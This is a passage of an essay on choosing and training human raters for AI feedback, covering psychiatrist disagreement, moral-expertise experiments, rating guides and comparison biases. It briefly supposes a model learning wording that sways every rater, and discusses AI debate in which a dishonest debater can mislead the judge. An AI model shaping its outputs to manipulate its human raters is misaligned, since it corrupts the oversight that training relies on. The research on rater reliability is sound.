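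In interviews afterwards, C explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. A required only that the response didn't pose as therapy and that it suggested professional help. A's first question about any response was "could this hurt someone?", while psychiatrist B worried about safe replies so cold that the user would close the chat and never try again. C cared most about whether a reply suited the user's culture and circumstances. B also remarked that there is no objective test for a good response. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies, and that an average of the three represents none of them.

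The explanation of the dispute over boundaries is convincing, because C described a standard and the scores fit it. The evidence for the wider claim about philosophies is weaker. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so its effect can't be separated from that person's habits in using a five-point scale. The researchers also analyzed the interviews to explain disagreements they had already measured. All three psychiatrists had trained in the United States, and none rated the same response twice, so nobody knows how consistent each one's ratings were.

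The harm scores are also confusing. Jafari and colleagues first describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but later interpret C's averages of over 4.7 on the two harm factors as a sign that C saw more harm than the others did. If 5 meant the least harm, C instead thought the responses were safe but inadequate.

The ICC probably overstates the problem for training. It falls when the responses are all of similar quality, because there is little real variation for raters to detect. It also falls when one rater is consistently stricter than the others. Most preference data consists of pairwise comparisons, where such strictness largely cancels out because the rater would apply it to both answers. But a psychiatrist who gives nearly everything a 2 for boundaries offers almost no help in choosing between two answers.

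Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels, which seems right. The HealthBench figures are a reason not to extend the result to all of medicine, because the doctors' general strictness hardly mattered in HealthBench. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped their panel. They argue that longer training might produce conformity and that agreement would require someone to abandon a defensible position.

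That is true of the psychiatrists, but the developer could instead decide, or ask a representative group to decide, whether a chatbot must say that it is not a professional. This is a decision about the product or about public policy, and once it is made, any attentive person can check whether a response complies.

### Putting the expertise into the questions

A second mental health study, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations...* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), used experts in roughly this way to examine how chatbots answer people with psychosis. The researchers consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists, and wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the response validates the user's delusion or fails to suggest professional help. They tried these on three practice cases and rewrote the criteria that raters disagreed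 on.

Two raters without clinical training then applied the criteria to 64 responses, making 448 judgments each. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These two studies don't show that laypeople are more reliable than psychiatrists, because they used different tasks, scales and statistics, and the psychosis study covered a single condition with only 16 user messages. A fair comparison would have both groups rate the same responses by the same criteria, then check their ratings against answers established in some other way. Reese and colleagues themselves think clinically trained raters might make the ratings more valid.

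The agreement also has a drawback, because the criteria had already settled the questions on which psychiatrists might differ. A response scores badly if it challenges the delusion, gives any practical advice beyond a referral, or encourages the user to keep talking. Under these criteria, the ideal response is a brief referral, which is close to what psychiatrist B feared would drive people away. Reese and colleagues also note that, under clinical guidelines, clinicians encourage patients to reconsider their beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against questioning them. If the criteria are mistaken, two raters who apply them carefully will agree on the wrong verdict.

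Still, this is a sensible use of scarce experts, because five clinicians can argue over seven sentences but not over every response. Other clinicians can also read the sentences and object to them.

### When an expert is worth the price

Suppose a lay rating costs $1 and a dietitian's costs $12. The developer has both groups judge 200 diet answers, after at least two specialists have independently established whether each answer is safe. Lay raters are right 70% of the time and dietitians 90%. Those figures are accurate to within about 6 and 4 percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap.

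The next step is to test panels of lay raters on the same items. If their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict of nine raters will be right 90% of the time. Nine lay ratings cost $9, less than one dietitian's rating, so the developer should hire the panel.

If the panel is still right only 70% of the time, lay raters are making the same mistakes, perhaps because few know what very low calorie diets do to the body. Extra lay ratings then don't improve accuracy. Over 100 answers, dietitians cost $1,100 more than single lay raters and get 20 more verdicts right, or $55 for each additional correct verdict.

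An expert is worth hiring if the extra cost, divided by the gain in accuracy over the best cheaper arrangement, is less than the cost of a wrong verdict. Mistakenly approving a dangerous diet in a safety test may easily cost more than $55, and so may a shared error in training data, since the model will repeat it to many users. Misjudging a recipe probably costs less.

The best cheaper alternative to expert raters may be lay raters using criteria that experts wrote. Suppose dietitians charge $1,000 to write a checklist, and lay raters who use it are right 88% of the time on a fresh set of test items. Rating 10,000 answers this way costs $11,000, compared with $120,000 if dietitians rate them all. The dietitians would get 200 more verdicts right, at an extra $545 each. Unless avoiding a mistake is worth that much, the developer should keep the lay raters and the checklist, and send dietitians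 only the kinds of answers that the lay raters judged poorly on the test. It shouldn't wait for lay raters to disagree before calling in an expert, because they will agree when they make the same mistake.

The calculation only works for items with right answers. A developer can't score psychiatrists' answers on whether a chatbot must say it isn't a professional without first deciding which answer is right.

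## Choosing raters for moral judgment and character

The three psychiatrists all knew their subject but disagreed about what a chatbot should do for people who confide in it. Ordinary raters face smaller moral questions like this whenever they judge whether a joke is cruel or a refusal unfair. If dietitians should judge diets, perhaps people with good moral judgment should judge moral questions. Raters' values clearly affect their ratings, but it is much less clear that a developer can tell good moral judgment from bad when hiring.

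### How much ratings of harm depend on the rater

For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked about 4,300 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found social media comments in English. Each person rated 40 comments, five of which were quality checks, on a five-point scale. They then filled in a 36-statement questionnaire measuring six moral concerns, including Care (avoiding physical and emotional harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination).

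The regions differed reliably, but not by much. On a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive), average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China and other East and Southeast Asian countries) to 1.13 in Latin America and 1.19 in the Arab countries. Half the participants received a written definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the gaps between regions but did not close them.

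Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, far more than country (2.9%) or region (0.7%), so two people from the same country differed nearly as much as two people from different countries. Among the HealthBench doctors, individual differences explained only 2.4%. The 39.5% and 2.4% figures come from different scales and statistical models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of rater matters much more when the question is about offense.

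Moral values explain a small part of this. A person who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for Purity the difference was 0.05 points. The published averages and spreads imply that people's general readiness to take offense has a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points, so even a two-point difference in Care accounts for little of the variation. The rest could reflect values that the questionnaire misses, personal experience or how people use a five-point scale. In the Sinosphere, higher Care scores went with lower offensiveness ratings, although Davani and colleagues suspect that something unusual about their Chinese sample caused this.

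A second project, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), had 123 Americans of varied age and ethnicity each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Most rating projects collect three to five judgments per item. The researchers asked 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and counted a rater as calling it unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of them. They then dropped 19 raters for poor work.

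Safety experts at the company also labeled every conversation, and the raters' majority verdict differed from theirs on 34% of them. On 30% of the conversations, or about 105, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened on 4%.

There are more innocent explanations for that result than public carelessness about harm. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, and some of the questions were about matters like whether the chatbot had promoted a brand, which few people outside the company would consider a danger. A majority verdict also hides minority views, since a conversation counts as safe even if 45 of the remaining 104 raters call it unsafe.

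Aroyo and colleagues also compared groups, mainly to illustrate how the data could be used. Latino raters agreed with one another most on one measure, and white raters did on two others. The samples, 22 Latino and 25 white raters, are too small to tell us much about Americans in general. Raters from both India and the United States rated a companion set of 990 conversations.

For *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026), 543 people in Britain and the United States labeled the social meaning of online comments, such as support, conflict or romance. Gender, age and education had modest effects on the labels they chose, and the platform a comment came from mattered more than anything about the rater. The raters' backgrounds may have mattered less than they do in judgments of harm because these raters were judging what a comment conveys.

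*Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people from different backgrounds judge AI-generated images, asked raters to score harm to themselves separately from harm to others, each from 0 to 4. The distinction is useful because a nurse, for example, may be unmoved by a picture of a wound and still think it would upset a child. With only a single question about harm, she would have to guess which answer the developer wants.

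A developer that recruits raters by nationality or ethnicity will capture only a small part of how people disagree about harm. Most of the disagreement is between individuals within the same group, and a developer might reasonably want to know which individuals to trust.

### Measuring character

There is no good evidence that developers can measure honesty, conscientiousness, impartiality, willingness to revise a view or moral seriousness in applicants and get better moral ratings by selecting for any of them. All five traits seem desirable in a rater, but they fall short as selection criteria in different ways, and some are at least testable.

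Conscientiousness is the easiest to measure, because psychologists have standard questionnaires for it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) gave one such questionnaire, which covers five broad traits, to 51 Hungarian high school students, who then looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. The trait most strongly linked with accuracy depended on whether the researchers scored the answers against the labels in the public database that supplied the X-rays or against the verdicts of a panel of radiologists, and the two links ran in opposite directions. An employer who had screened these students by personality would have hired different people depending on which set of labels it treated as correct.

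*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers' political knowledge, education, attention to the news and time spent on the survey did not reliably predict how well their text labels matched those of other human coders. The sample was so small that only a very strong relationship would have shown up. Neither study concerned moral questions, and conscientious people may still rate a little better. But a questionnaire also depends on truthful answers, and an applicant for a rating job can easily see that "I am careful and thorough" is the answer to give.

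The same problem rules out asking people whether they are honest. Researchers can check particular statements, though. For example, Cercas Curry and colleagues compared what participants told them about their age and background with their profiles on Prolific, the site that supplied the participants. This catches some liars, but it doesn't show whether someone who told the truth about their age also read the comments before labeling them. None of these studies tested whether more honest people give better ratings.

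Impartiality is more promising, because it can be tested without knowing the right answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving them white- or African American-sounding names. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. We can tell that the name shouldn't have mattered without knowing whether a particular applicant deserved the job.

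A developer could test raters in the same way. Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs of chatbot replies, mixed in with other work. Each reply helps a user complain about a noisy neighbor, and the replies in a pair are identical except for the neighbor's name. In 20 pairs, the rater objects to only one of the replies. That reply has the English-sounding name in 16 pairs and the Arabic-sounding name in 4. If the rater were merely inconsistent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. If the developer tested only this rater, that would be fairly strong evidence of partiality. But a developer that tests 100 raters should expect about one to look this partial by chance, so it should retest before dismissing anyone.

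The test has two limits. A rater who approves of every complaint, however vicious, passes it perfectly. And deciding which details are irrelevant is itself partly a moral judgment. Most people would agree that the neighbor's name is irrelevant, but they would disagree about whether a joke about stammering is equally acceptable from a person who stammers and a person who doesn't.

Willingness to revise a view is also easy to observe but hard to score. In the X-ray study, students recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's opinion and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was wrong on 15 of the 50 by the database's labels, because a student who always defers to the AI isn't showing good judgment. Telling open-mindedness from gullibility therefore requires an answer key, and even in this medical example the key was disputed. The radiologists judged 23 of the 50 X-rays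 too unclear to call, and the direction in which the students over-relied on the AI depended on how Baltay and colleagues treated those X-rays. Moral questions would have no answer key, except where a rater had misunderstood a plain fact.

Moral seriousness is hard to define, but it might mean trying to get a moral question right instead of reporting one's first reaction. Raters' written reasons could offer some evidence of it. *Just a strange pic* used an AI tool to detect appeals to moral values such as care, loyalty and authority in raters' comments. But the tool only identifies which values people invoke, and people can invoke values glibly. None of these rater studies tested whether more serious people judge better. The closest evidence comes from experiments on people who think about moral questions for a living.

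### Whether there are moral experts

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they differ about what it consists of. Philosophers have an interest in this conclusion because it favors their own training.

A more demanding test is whether irrelevant details sway philosophers less than other people. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran this test with versions of the trolley problem. In one version, called Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, called Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. Many people think pushing is worse. One explanation is the doctrine of double effect,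 which goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas and holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect.

A person's moral judgments shouldn't depend on which case they read first. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. About two thirds of them accepted the doctrine of double effect after reading the cases in one order, and fewer than a third did after reading them in the reverse order.

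Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), looked for conditions under which expertise would help. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest.

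The order of the cases still affected how people rated them. Of all participants who read Switch and Push, 24% rated the two equally bad when Switch came first and 45% did when Push came first. Philosophers were no more resistant to this effect than other academics. The instruction to reflect made people less likely overall to treat the cases alike, but it didn't reduce the effect of order. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who reported being familiar with the problem, having a stable opinion about it or having expertise in it. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% or 56% rated the cases equally, depending on the order. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance.

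The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One program will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. The researchers described the same outcomes to some people as lives saved and to others as deaths. In the first such scenario they saw, 32% of philosophers took the gamble when the options mentioned lives saved and 79% when they mentioned deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

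The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that experiments like the 2012 one are odd tests of expertise. Most philosophers already have a view on the trolley problem, so you would expect them to repeat it whether or not they are experts. Since some didn't, she asks whether those people were really experts, or whether the experiment measured passing reactions instead of the considered judgments philosophers rely on. She also points out that order seems to have changed only a minority's view of the doctrine, about 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethicists.

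The 2015 results answer part of this, because philosophers who reported stable views were affected as much as the rest. They also partly support Rini, because the order of the trolley cases no longer changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine (59% in one order and 62% in the other). Perhaps philosophers' principles are steadier than their reactions to cases. Another reply is that the wording effect may be reasonable if people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, since experts would know the numbers are meant to be exact, but they don't rule out some other rational explanation.

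In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople on five such effects, with mixed results. The lives-saved wording swayed both groups. In another scenario, a man can save five swimmers by drawing a shark toward a fisherman. Laypeople's answers changed when the question mentioned the fisherman's death instead of the swimmers' rescue, while ethicists' answers didn't change detectably. Horvath and Wiegmann suggest that philosophers might turn out to be more reliable in particular respects, which only experiments could identify. Even that is uncertain, because the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers accepted in the discussion under the article that the shark result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once.

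The experiments are more discouraging for a rating operation than for philosophy, because raters move straight from one item to the next, without the years a philosopher can take to revise a first reaction. Developers can counter order effects without hiring experts by showing each rater the items in a different random order. The effects then become random error and tend to cancel. Wording effects are harder to deal with because the chatbot produces the wording. If a model learns to describe every plan in terms of the people it will help, its wording will push all the raters, including philosophers, in the same direction.

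These experiments measure stability rather than correctness, however, and a person can hold terrible values very steadily. A developer could show that someone is a moral expert only if it already knew which moral judgments were correct, and then it would have less need of the expert. Philosophers have a more modest skill that is easier to check. They can work out what a principle implies and notice when two rules conflict. That is a reason to have them help write the rating instructions, much as clinicians wrote criteria for lay raters in the study of chatbots and psychosis.

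### Superjudges

Irving and Askell offer a different reason to hope for good judges. They thought debate between AI systems might amplify whatever the human judge brings to it. A judge who corrects a bias once someone points it out would reward debaters for doing so, while one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would reward them for confirming it. If so, debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability. They call this only an intuition, and nobody knew whether most people are above that threshold.

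Their model for finding good judges is the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team had large numbers of volunteers forecast world events. Some amateurs forecast much better than their peers and many professionals, and stayed better over several years.

That persistence matters because a lucky streak is unlikely to continue. If a thousand people each guess ten coin flips, about one will get all ten right, and that person can expect to get about five right the next year. The best forecasters didn't fall back toward the average, so their early scores must have reflected something lasting, and an organizer could use those scores to select them. They also seemed less prone to common biases, and they did even better in teams. Part of their skill came from methods that other people could learn. Irving and Askell hoped similar research would let developers find or train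 "superjudges".

After an election, we can score everyone who forecast it, but no event shows whether a chatbot should have helped a man write a harsh letter to his dying father. Irving and Askell recognize this difficulty. They want to use debate on questions that have no other source of truth, where nobody can measure whether the judge was right.

They propose to start with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge doesn't, and to move gradually toward questions about values. They also list ways to identify good judges, such as comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or recognized experts. They would prefer filters that work without an independent source of truth, but they accept that someone must first validate these filters on questions with known answers and check that the filters don't bias the choice of judges.

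The weak point is the step from factual questions to moral ones. Irving and Askell think the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over between subjects even though knowledge often doesn't. That is plausible for part of moral judgment, since someone who notices a missing premise in an argument about physics may well notice one in an argument about euthanasia. But moral judgment also involves deciding how much weight to give things like suffering, freedom and loyalty, and success at factual debates doesn't indicate whether a person weighs these well.

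Choosing raters by their agreement with other judges would also screen out people who object to slavery in a society that accepts it. A better standard is to compare raters' judgments with what they themselves might think after more reflection, but philosophers who took time to reflect were as sensitive to the order of the cases as those who didn't.

Some failures of judgment have nothing to do with character. Irving and Askell tried a debate between two people about a question in theoretical computer science, with one of them arguing for the false answer. Even the layperson who was present sided with the liar, because of a misunderstanding about what the question meant, which the honest debater hadn't noticed. Letting a judge ask questions throughout a second debate fixed the problem.

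### Who decides what good character is

The argument for selecting raters on moral grounds is that a reward model learns its raters' preferences. If most of them enjoy it when a chatbot humiliates someone, a chatbot trained on their ratings will learn to humiliate its users, millions of people who had no say in who was hired. On this view, people who don't care whether they do harm shouldn't define good behavior. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* supports a version of this argument. It holds that a developer who wants raters to supply evidence about difficult moral questions should give priority to people with better judgment and may exclude others.

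The objection is that whoever selects for virtue will select for their own idea of it. A company that recruited people with high scores on Care could say it was hiring kind people, but in most regions it would also get raters who take offense slightly more easily. Personality tests carry the same risk. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that personality was related to views about free will even among people with verified expertise, so an employer who selects for temperament may also be selecting for opinions.

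The objection also has a political form, that relying on moral experts is undemocratic. *Liberal-Democratic Values and Philosophers' Beliefs about Moral Expertise* (Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2023) discusses William R. Smith's suggestion that this worry explains why some philosophers doubt that moral expertise exists. Smith himself thinks moral expertise is compatible with democracy. He seems right that a society can take expert advice and still vote, but raters' judgments go directly into training without a vote.

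The objection is strong against hiring for virtue, but it doesn't show that a developer should take whoever applies. Doing so is also a form of selection, because who applies depends on the pay, the platform and the hours. A handful of workers produced most of Anthropic's 2022 data, and nobody chose them to represent anyone's morals.

Separating carelessness from disagreement resolves much of the dispute. A developer can exclude raters who don't read the conversations without taking a moral side, because their ratings don't express a moral view, unlike those of someone who reads the conversations and has a higher tolerance for crude jokes. The practical question is which selection method can tell these two kinds of rater apart.

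The studies of personality give a developer no reason to think that selecting raters by trait would make ratings more accurate, and doing so might change the opinions in the data without the developer knowing.

Raters' observed conduct is a better guide. The DICES researchers looked at how often each rater finished a conversation in under half, a third or a quarter of the median time of two minutes, and Cercas Curry and colleagues repeated three items to see whether raters gave the same answers. These checks don't measure wisdom, but they do detect people who aren't trying. They can also flag sincere raters. The DICES team treated giving every conversation the same label as a sign of poor work. It usually is, but a person who believes that words alone can't make a chatbot unsafe would do the same. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that sincere disagreement is still hard to separate from error.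 Asking a rater who gives uniform labels to explain a few of them would take little time, and the neighbor test could show whether a rater who reads carefully is also being fair.

Representative sampling prevents a developer from quietly choosing the judgments it likes, though it doesn't improve anyone's judgment. The sample has to be large because individuals differ so much. If people's readiness to take offense has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average of five raters will typically differ from the population's average by about 0.36. That is nearly as large as the gap between the most and least easily offended regions in Davani's study. With 100 raters, the typical error falls to 0.08. A project that collects three to five ratings per item, always from the same few people, will therefore get results that depend mostly on who happened to be in the group, even if it recruited them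 at random. Where a minority's preferences differ greatly from the majority's, as Coyne notes, the developer may still need to give the minority's ratings extra weight.

A deliberating panel lets people hear one another's reasons before they decide. Irving and Askell suggest that several people who talk a question through might do better than a majority vote. Talking may help most when people have misread something, as in the computer science debate, and is less likely to help with settled differences like those between the three psychiatrists. Discussion can also produce inconsistent results. The radiologists in the X-ray study resolved their disagreements by talking, without a fixed rule, so two images with the same set of initial grades could get different final grades, as Baltay and colleagues note. None of these works tests whether panels reach better moral verdicts than individuals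 do.

Panels are also slow, so a developer can't use one for every output. Suppose users ask a chatbot for jokes to tell about a colleague at a retirement party, and some mention that the colleague stammers. A panel could spend an afternoon discussing whether the chatbot should ever joke about a stammer, then write a rule and the reasons for it. A large sample of the public could say how hurtful particular jokes are. Raters who have passed the checks on their conduct could then apply the rule to thousands of replies. The developer should publish how many raters it removed and on what grounds, because people outside the company can't otherwise tell whether it dropped them for carelessness or for disagreeing.

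## Writing instructions and training raters

A panel can decide that a chatbot shouldn't joke about a colleague's stammer, but the raters who apply the rule didn't hear the panel's discussion. They have only the written guide, some examples and whatever training the developer gives them. If the guide doesn't define a word, each rater decides what it means, as the mixed group judging the diet answer did with "harmful".

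### Three readings of "helpful"

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses "helpful" as its example. One rater takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

Suppose a user writes that her mother moved into a care home last week and phones her at work ten times a day. The user feels awful, can't visit before Sunday and asks what to do. Answer A explains why people often call repeatedly after a move. Answer B tells her she is a good daughter. Answer C suggests agreeing on two fixed times for calls and asking the staff to keep her mother company at the worst time of day.

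If a third of the raters hold each reading, each answer gets a third of the votes. Two raters picked at random will agree one time in three, no more often than if they had guessed. Yet each rater might repeat their own answer next month, so a test of self-consistency would not reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the right response depends on the cause. The developer might personalize the chatbot if people want different things from it, but should fix the question if they only read the word differently.

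Some evidence suggests that raters can separate these readings when asked. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) examines advice that offers comfort in place of practical help. Lay raters' helpfulness scores correlated at only 0.42 with the researchers' scores for how well an answer served the user's goal. But when the raters matched answers to four plain descriptions, such as one of comfort replacing help, they picked the intended description 73% to 96% of the time, depending on the type of answer.

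A guide could therefore replace "Is this answer helpful?" with three questions:

| Reading | Question | Boundary case |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | Does the answer tell the user something true and relevant that she didn't already say? | Restating her problem in medical language fails. |
| Comforting | Does it respond to the feeling she described, without claiming to know things it can't? | "You are a good daughter" fails. "Feeling guilty doesn't mean you did something wrong" passes. |
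| Practical | Does it suggest a step she could take within the limits she gave? | "Go and see her this afternoon" fails, because she can't visit before Sunday. |

A developer that needs one overall verdict must also say which question takes priority. This user asked what to do, so the guide might put the practical question first and use the others to break ties. The person or group whose judgment the guide is meant to express should decide that ranking.

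Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much raters decide for themselves when nobody tells them how to rank principles. They took 21 principles for chatbots and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which of two answers each principle favored. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. Where at least one principle favored an answer and none opposed it, human raters chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in another safety dataset. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. That is harsh on raters who didn't have this list of principles, and some of the mistakes may be GPT-4o's.

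### From a draft to certified raters

Faults are easiest to fix when the developer catches them before any rater sees the guide. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training specialized models, recommends using an AI model to screen the draft for undefined terms, unclear scales and missing edge cases.

The guide should also tell raters what to do when they are unsure. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) let raters search the web briefly if they couldn't tell whether a symptom was serious, but told them to trust their own feeling if they were unsure whether a question mattered emotionally to the patient. The difference makes sense because a search can settle only the first question. The paper also had all raters consider the definition of "applicable" before "not applicable". A fixed order makes raters more consistent with each other, but if the definition they consider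 first has an advantage, it biases them all in the same direction.

The next step is a pilot, for which *Thomson* recommends a varied batch with many edge cases. Raters should work alone and write a reason for each verdict. The developer then compares the reasons even where the verdicts agree, since one rater may choose answer C for its plan and another for its brevity. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public dataset, about 49% of raters' written reasons contained words related to correctness, and 16.5% contained words related to helpfulness. Counting words is a crude but quick way to see what raters pay attention to. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters for their most thorough kind of check.

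Researchers revise the guide after the pilot, but at some point they have to stop. For *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors treat students fairly, three raters labeled a shared sample, discussed their disagreements and refined the guide over four workshops. The researchers then froze the guide and reported the labels the raters gave before any further discussion. Agreement after discussion partly reflects how persuasive individual raters were.

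For final labels, *Thomson* instead recommends sending disputed items back to the raters, with a neutral expert named in advance to break deadlocks, and treating the reconciled answers as correct. That suits a question like whether a contract contains a certain clause. But when the question is how hurtful a joke is, this method discards evidence of how raters' opinions differ and substitutes the expert's opinion.

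Raters take a certification test after they practice. For practice, *MedMeta* (2026), a test of AI summaries of medical research, gave raters worked examples with the correct scores and the passages that justified them. The certification test should use new items, because raters can memorize the practice ones. If the pass mark is 27 out of 30, a rater who is right on 95% of items has a 94% chance of passing, and one who is right on 80% has a 12% chance. With three attempts on fresh tests, the weaker rater's chance rises to 32%, so a certificate is little evidence of accuracy if retakes are unlimited.

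Raters need recalibration after their initial training because their standards drift and the guide changes. The developer will notice if one rater drifts, because that rater will agree less often with colleagues. But agreement stays high if all the raters drift together, perhaps because they have grown used to a model's habits. The developer can detect this shared drift only by repeating items with settled answers every few weeks in new wording. It should also store the version of the guide with every rating, or it will mistake a change in the rules for a change in the model.

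### Scores or comparisons

Developers favor comparisons partly because they believe people make them more reliably than they give scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this belief in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, written for the CoMeDi workshop on rater disagreement. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 conversations from Anthropic's 2022 data, each with two answers, in both ways at different times. In one task, the students scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose A, B or neither, and said whether the better answer was a little or much better. Two students judged each item.

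Raters agreed no more when comparing answers than when scoring them. Weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes wide disagreements more than narrow ones, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. When Dsouza and Kovatchev looked only at which answer came out ahead, the figures were 0.38 for the scores and 0.40 for the comparisons. Agreement rose a great deal when they dropped the items with the widest disagreements, but a rise was inevitable.

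A student's scores also agreed with that student's direct comparisons only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' comparisons agreed (59%). Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scores and comparisons probably measure different things. They may be right, but no student did the same task twice, so some of the difference could be ordinary inconsistency. Dsouza and Kovatchev also left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that comparisons are better, but it can't show which format works best with a clear guide, or which gives more correct answers.

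In a later experiment, experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from scores.

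Each expert scored a painting once per quality but compared it with about 24 others, so random errors were more likely to cancel out in the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal. A five-point scale also gives many of the 50 paintings in a category the same score, while comparisons can separate them. Unlike the students, these experts judged specific, named qualities.

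Comparisons alone don't show whether the winner is any good, so Zhao and colleagues set the scale using the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, then used comparisons to rank the rest. A rating operation could similarly ask raters which of two care-home answers is better, and then whether the better one is good enough to send.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that irrelevant features reversed about 35% of AI judges' comparisons between two answers, but only 9% of their scores for single answers. These figures may not hold for people, but a developer could run the test on its raters by adding headings or a confident opening to the worse answer.

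### Ties, order and timing

Suppose 100 raters compare two explanations of a tax rule, A and B. Twenty have a good reason to prefer A, and ten have a good reason to prefer B. Forty see no difference, and thirty don't understand the rule. If the form forces a choice and those last seventy guess, A wins by about 55 to 45. The developer can't distinguish this result from a real 55 to 45 split among 100 informed raters.

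"Equal" and "cannot judge" should be separate buttons because developers need to respond to them differently. Many "equal" votes suggest that the answers are too similar to be worth comparing, while many "cannot judge" votes mean that the developer has the wrong raters or an unclear guide. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to track how often raters use such options and not to penalize them for it. A careless rater could use either button to avoid work, but raters who are penalized for honest doubt will go back to guessing.

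One way order can matter is through the position of the answers on the screen. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) forced four AI judges to choose between two summaries, then swapped the summaries' positions. The judges picked the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose the first answer more often than the second, 43% to 37%, but they had also given those answers higher scores individually, so the first answers were probably better. Randomizing the position prevents this bias from favoring either model.

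Question order is harder to deal with. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 raters to five versions of a task about hate speech and offensive language, using the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions. Raters marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5% when they judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language. Models trained on the five sets of labels also made different predictions. No answer key showed which version was right, so a developer that reports how much hate speech its model produces should also report how it presented the questions to raters.

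The way text appears on the screen can sway people. On compar:IA, a French government site where visitors choose between anonymous chatbots, some answers were randomly shown either gradually, as the model wrote them, or all at once, from storage. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also rated the instant version as more superficial and called it incorrect more often. So raters' written reasons don't always reveal what swayed them. At least with hired raters, a developer can easily avoid this effect by showing both answers in full at the same time.

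Repeating a task with the same form won't expose these effects. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of AI annotators, distinguishes whether labels repeat under one design from whether they stay the same under another, equally reasonable one. A pilot can test the second by giving half the raters a different version of the form. If the model that wins under one version loses under the other, the result depends on the form.

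### What raters think the model can do

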